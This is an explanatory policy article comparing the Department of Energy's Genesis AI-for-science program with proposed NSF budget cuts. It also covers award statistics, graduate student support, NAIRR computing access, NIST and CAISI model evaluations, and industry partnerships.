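Scientists who depend on the Office of Science want Congress to avoid that choice by increasing the budget. In September the Energy Sciences Coalition asked the administration to request at least $10 billion for the office in fiscal 2028, $1.6 billion above the 2026 level. The increase would include $600 million for Genesis and other national projects in fields such as quantum technology and fusion, and $400 million for foundational research. The coalition's top priority is the physical sciences and other core fields, which suggests that its members do not expect Genesis to provide enough support for those fields.

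### What Congress may provide for 2027

The 2027 request had no budget line for Genesis. The program was to draw on the $1.2 billion for the AI and quantum office, which would also pay for new AI supercomputers. Both chambers rejected that request, Wilkinson reported on 23 November. The Senate's draft instead caps Genesis funding at about $468 million across three DOE offices.

The $468 million ceiling is the most that DOE may spend on Genesis, and the money would come from within those offices' budgets, so it is not an increase of that amount. Physicists may welcome the ceiling because it limits how much of their offices' money can go to Genesis.

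None of this was settled by early December. The continuing resolution keeps DOE at its 2026 funding level until 11 December. DOE has told applicants that it plans a second Genesis competition in fiscal 2027 but that the money depends on Congress.

Gil has lobbied members of both parties for months. He told Axios that he also wants a law to make Genesis permanent, so it can survive a change of administration. He has some reason for hope, because AI at the national laboratories has long had support from both parties. The Biden administration proposed a similar program, Frontiers in AI for Science, Security, and Technology, but it never got past planning, as IFP notes. Congress's reluctance in 2026 may have more to do with the price and the lack of clear goals than with the idea.

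### Comparing the money with the cuts

The table shows what share of NSF's losses Genesis could cover under three counts of its funding. The strictest includes only the $150 million in new civilian money. A more generous count treats the Senate's whole $468 million ceiling as new. The most generous includes both rounds of DOE awards, $614 million, as if all of it were new and DOE would repeat it every year, though neither is true.

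| Loss at NSF | Size | $150 million | $468 million | $614 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested cut to AI, 2027 | $310 million | 48% | 151% | 198% |
| Research money held back, 2026 | $1.4 billion | 11% | 33% | 44% |
| House bill, 2027 | $1.75 billion | 9% | 27% | 35% |
| Requested cut to all of NSF, 2027 | $4.8 billion | 3% | 10% | 13% |
| Senate draft, 2027 | None | – | – | – |

Only the generous counts of Genesis money are large enough to cover the cut to NSF's AI spending, and none comes close to covering the larger losses. Industry's $2.5 billion would exceed the House cut if it were taken at face value and companies gave it all in one year, but most of it can pay only for computing. The table has no row for NIST because the administration wants to raise NIST's AI budget.

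Each NSF budget also has to be compared with the DOE budget from the same proposal. The $310 million cut to NSF's AI funding is in the president's request. That request gives DOE's new office $1.2 billion but also cuts the Office of Science, so DOE's science budget would grow by only about $100 million. NSF's losses should be compared with that increase, not the full $1.2 billion. The $100 million would cover a third of the AI cut and 2% of the cut to NSF as a whole.

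Under the House bill, NSF would lose $1.75 billion and DOE would not get the $1.2 billion. The Senate draft would give NSF about $50 million more than in 2026, so there would be almost nothing to make up for, and any new money for Genesis would be a gain for American science. NSF's budget matters far more to this comparison than the Genesis budget does, because the two chambers are $1.8 billion apart on NSF, almost four times the most the Senate would let DOE spend on Genesis.

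Even the Senate's budget would help researchers only if NSF spent it. NSF held back $1.4 billion in 2026, and it is unknown how much of that would have gone to AI. If AI's share matched its share of NSF's planned spending in 2025, about 11%, AI would have lost roughly $150 million, about as much as the 2025 law added at DOE. AI may well have lost less, since NSF seems to have protected it, and NSF can still award the money late. The new DOE money might therefore have been enough to cover the delay in AI funding for that year, but DOE has no similar $150 million for 2027.

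## Does Genesis do the same work for the same people?

Genesis funds many of the same university researchers as NSF, but it pays them to apply AI to other sciences, usually for less than a year. It supports little research into AI itself and could replace only a small part of the student support that NSF would lose under the president's 2027 request. Testing the most advanced AI models remains mostly NIST's job.

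### Using AI and studying AI

The larger awards of October 2026 illustrate what Genesis pays for. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company, leads a project to build a digital twin, a computer model of its SPARC fusion device that engineers can use to test ways of running it. The University of California San Diego leads a team that will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, so that models trained on it can help researchers engineer hardier crops and useful microbes. MIT will use AI to speed up supercomputer calculations in particle physics. The Department of Energy chose these projects, which use AI as a tool, for what they could add to fusion, biology and physics.

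A typical NSF grant in AI is smaller and has a different purpose. The median NSF research grant is about $154,000 a year, enough for a professor to pay a graduate student or two and some other costs. The professor and students might study why a neural network gives the answers it does, or why it fails on data unlike its training data. In its 2027 request, NSF lists interpretability, robustness, the theory of algorithms and alternatives to deep learning among the foundational topics it would still support. A fusion company has little reason to pay for such work, which may take years and would help its competitors as much as itself.

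The two kinds of research overlap. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, for example, leads a Genesis project to develop AI that can run particle accelerators on its own. Operators won't give an AI system control of an accelerator if it might damage the machine, so the team will probably have to work on reliability, and other researchers may be able to use what it learns. This is the kind of by-product Kratsios expects. But the team will study reliability only as far as accelerators require, and nobody on a Genesis challenge is assigned to find out whether a method works in general.

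NSF also funds AI for science, and here Genesis could replace some of what researchers lose. Automated laboratories are the clearest overlap. The White House has assigned them jointly to DOE, NSF, NIST and the health department so that scientists anywhere in the country can run experiments remotely. NSF contributes its network of 20 such laboratories. A chemist who lost an NSF grant for AI-directed experiments could reasonably apply to Genesis, but a computer scientist who lost a grant for the theory of machine learning would struggle to find a topic that fits.

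NSF is also shifting toward the kind of research Genesis supports. Since 2019 it has paid for National AI Research Institutes, which link universities with companies and other agencies. Under the 2027 request, new investments in the institutes would support the Genesis order by funding AI for science and work combining AI with quantum technology. Foundational AI research could therefore shrink by more than the 32% that NSF's AI spending would lose overall, and Genesis would then be adding money to the kind of research NSF already favors. NSF doesn't publish separate figures for the two kinds of research.

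### Computing for academics

Researchers who study AI need computers that few universities can afford. The NSF-led National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) helps by providing resources from federal agencies and more than 25 private partners. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and has since supported over 800 research projects, according to NSF. Its stated goals include making AI more interpretable, secure and trustworthy, so it serves foundational research as well as AI for science.

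NAIRR has so far survived the cuts, and NSF is making it permanent. In September 2026 NSF announced an operations center that will run a single national portal and train users. The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads it in partnership with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem with the Launch of the NSF NAIRR Operations Center* (Bruch, 2026) puts the award at $35 million over five years. That is $7 million a year for coordination and support, and the computing has to come from NAIRR's partners and other programs. NSF also plans regional hubs with state and local governments to give researchers, students and teachers more access to computing.

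In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the CREATE AI Act, which would establish NAIRR in law. That would make it harder for a future administration to close NAIRR, but Congress would still have to fund it.

Public investment in shared computing is not keeping pace with the number of researchers who rely on it or the cost of the hardware, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. Ellen Zegura, the acting head of NSF's computer science directorate, accepts that NSF may be priced out of the most powerful AI systems. CPS-VO's *NSF's AI Agenda Focuses on Collaboration and Reducing Adoption Barriers* reports her view that NSF can still do a lot by supporting the next tier down, where she thinks many disruptive ideas begin.

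DOE can help with the top tier. Genesis teams get time on its supercomputers and access to AI agents and companies' models. A professor who wins an award may well have better computing than NAIRR could offer, but few professors will win one. Genesis chose about 300 projects in its first year, while NAIRR served about 900 research teams and educators in two and a half years, by Bruch's count. Outside scientists can also compete for time on DOE's supercomputers without a Genesis award, as they could before the program began.

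### Who wins the awards

Universities have done well in the Genesis competition. They lead 168 of the 278 projects that the Department of Energy selected in July, or 60%, while national laboratories lead 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. Universities also lead at least half of October's 12 larger projects, including teams at MIT, Harvard, UC San Diego and UC Irvine. Gil promised that universities would be a pillar of the mission, and in this competition they have been, although most of the earlier awards, from December 2025, went to projects at national laboratories.

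The sums are modest. If all 168 of the July awards to universities were for small teams, they would total between $84 million and $126 million. Six larger awards of about $13 million each, spread over three years, would add some $27 million a year. The high estimate for both is about $150 million, half of the $310 million a year that the administration wants to cut from AI at NSF. Professors would share this money with partners, but they also receive part of the awards that laboratories and companies lead. For comparison, NSF awarded colleges and universities $6.7 billion across all fields in fiscal 2025.

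Genesis awards are also harder to win than NSF grants. DOE received more than 5,000 applications, so the success rate was at most 5.6% for the 278 July projects, and it remained below 6% after October's additions. NSF planned for an 18% success rate in 2025 and expects 7% under the 2027 request.

| Award | Typical total | Length | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genesis, Phase I | $500,000 to $750,000 | About nine months | Below 6%, both phases |
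| Genesis, Phase II | $6 million to $15 million | Three years | Below 6%, both phases |
| NSF research grant, 2025 plan | About $580,000 | Three years | 18% |
| NSF research grant, 2027 request | About $700,000 | 3.2 years | 7% |

The comparison is a little unfair to Genesis, because NSF's rate is an average over many established programs, while a famous new competition attracts applicants with little chance of winning. A low rate also doesn't mean that the rejected proposals were poor. According to the House Science Committee, NSF's director testified in 2021 that the agency could afford only half of the proposals worth funding. Wright has similarly praised the quality of the Genesis applications. Still, a professor who loses an NSF grant can't count on Genesis to replace it.

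A small Genesis award and an average NSF grant are worth about the same in total, but the Genesis team has to spend the money in nine months, a quarter of the time. That suits a company or laboratory with staff ready to start. A professor could hardly admit a doctoral student with only nine months of funding, especially when most of these projects will end after that.

Genesis falls furthest short in supporting students. Under the 2027 request, NSF would support 27,200 fewer graduate students than it planned to in 2025. To make up for that, each of the roughly 300 Genesis projects would have to support about 90. NSF would also support 1,000 postdoctoral researchers instead of 4,500. The executive order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships at DOE's laboratories, but only for work that applies AI to the mission's challenges, and only if Congress provides the money.

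The law also sets NSF a target of giving 16.5% of most of its research and education money to institutions in states and territories that have historically received little of it. In 2025, NSF gave them 20.5%. The executive order sets no such target for Genesis, though DOE received applications from all 50 states.

### Who tests the models

NIST's AI specialists work on a different problem, which is how to measure what an AI system can do and how it fails. They develop test methods and write voluntary standards and guidance for companies, such as the 2023 AI Risk Management Framework. In July 2026 NIST introduced the AI Technology Evaluation. Alexandra Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that the program will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. Exclusive data can make a test fairer, because a model that saw the questions during training can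 score well without having the skill.

CAISI has agreements with AI companies that let its staff examine advanced models before their public release. In May 2026, NIST said CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. The staff look for security weaknesses and for abilities that could threaten national security, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also study foreign models.

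A research platform doesn't do CAISI's job of finding out what a general-purpose model could help anyone do, including criminals. The fusion team has to know whether its model predicts one machine's behavior well enough to be useful. DOE also relies on AI companies for some of the models and computing that Genesis uses, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with them. CAISI has close ties to the industry too, since the commerce secretary made it the companies' main point of contact in the government.

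NIST takes part in Genesis, but its projects there do not replace its evaluations of AI models. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, says the agency is working with companies to apply AI to manufacturing and cybersecurity. NIST will also help build the automated laboratories and develop AI that detects biological threats early. In all of these projects, NIST is using AI for a practical purpose, as DOE does.

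DOE's laboratories do some comparable testing, mainly for weapons risks. They have classified knowledge that CAISI lacks, and NNSA has worked with Anthropic since 2024 to test whether its Claude models could help someone build a nuclear weapon. Ten of the laboratories also joined Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS), an interagency federal group that CAISI oversees. Both efforts began before Genesis. They add to CAISI's work in areas where DOE is the expert but don't cover the general test methods and standards that NIST produces.

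The administration wants to more than double CAISI's funding, so CAISI doesn't need Genesis to make up for a budget cut, but it has other problems. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It also had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026).

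The halt in publishing matters because outsiders can't check or reuse a test they can't read. In August, the White House finalized a voluntary framework for testing advanced models, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had not released the text. More money for Genesis would neither restart publishing nor make the framework public.

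Congress may widen CAISI's role. In June the House Science Committee amended a bill on CAISI so that the center would research ways to explain how AI models work and track how far AI can do AI research by itself. Research on explaining models is foundational AI research, so NIST could do a little of what NSF might have to drop. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed raising the center's authorized funding to $100 million but withdrew the amendment.

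### Companies, data and access

Companies play a much larger role in Genesis than in most NSF research. In December 2025 DOE announced agreements with 24 companies, universities and philanthropic organizations. Gil told Wilkinson that the consortium of outside partners grew from about 40 members in July 2026 to about 70 by November. Of the 342 institutions taking part in the July projects, 157 are companies and 142 are universities.

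The executive order leaves the main terms of these partnerships to the energy secretary, who must write standard agreements for sharing data and models. The secretary must also set policies on who owns, licenses and sells inventions, including those from AI-directed experiments. Outside users have to meet strict rules on cybersecurity, privacy, classified information and export controls, and DOE must vet them to "the highest standards". The order says partnerships should "maximize public benefit", but it doesn't require teams to publish their data or models.

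These rules make sense for a system that connects nuclear weapons laboratories, but they could also keep out some of the people NSF supports. Eric Yu, an AI researcher at the University of North Carolina, told Liu that many professors, especially those with a Chinese background, rely on NSF because its funding comes on more neutral terms. The order doesn't exclude foreign students or researchers, so how many are kept out will depend largely on how strictly DOE applies the vetting.

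A chemist can do useful work with a company's model that is available only through a website or programming interface, but a researcher who wants to know how the model works usually has to examine its internal parameters, which companies rarely share. If the company changes or withdraws the model, other scientists may be unable to repeat experiments that used it. Free access can also end, leaving a laboratory that has built its methods around one product to pay whatever the company charges.

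NAIRR also depends on donations from companies, so an academic who prefers it to Genesis still relies on them. The consortium has about 70 members, which gives DOE some choice of suppliers. Gil answers that DOE needs partners because its own funding is limited, and he has pressed Congress about the government's shortage of AI supercomputers. More federal machines would make both programs less dependent on companies for computing, though researchers would still need open models to run on those machines.
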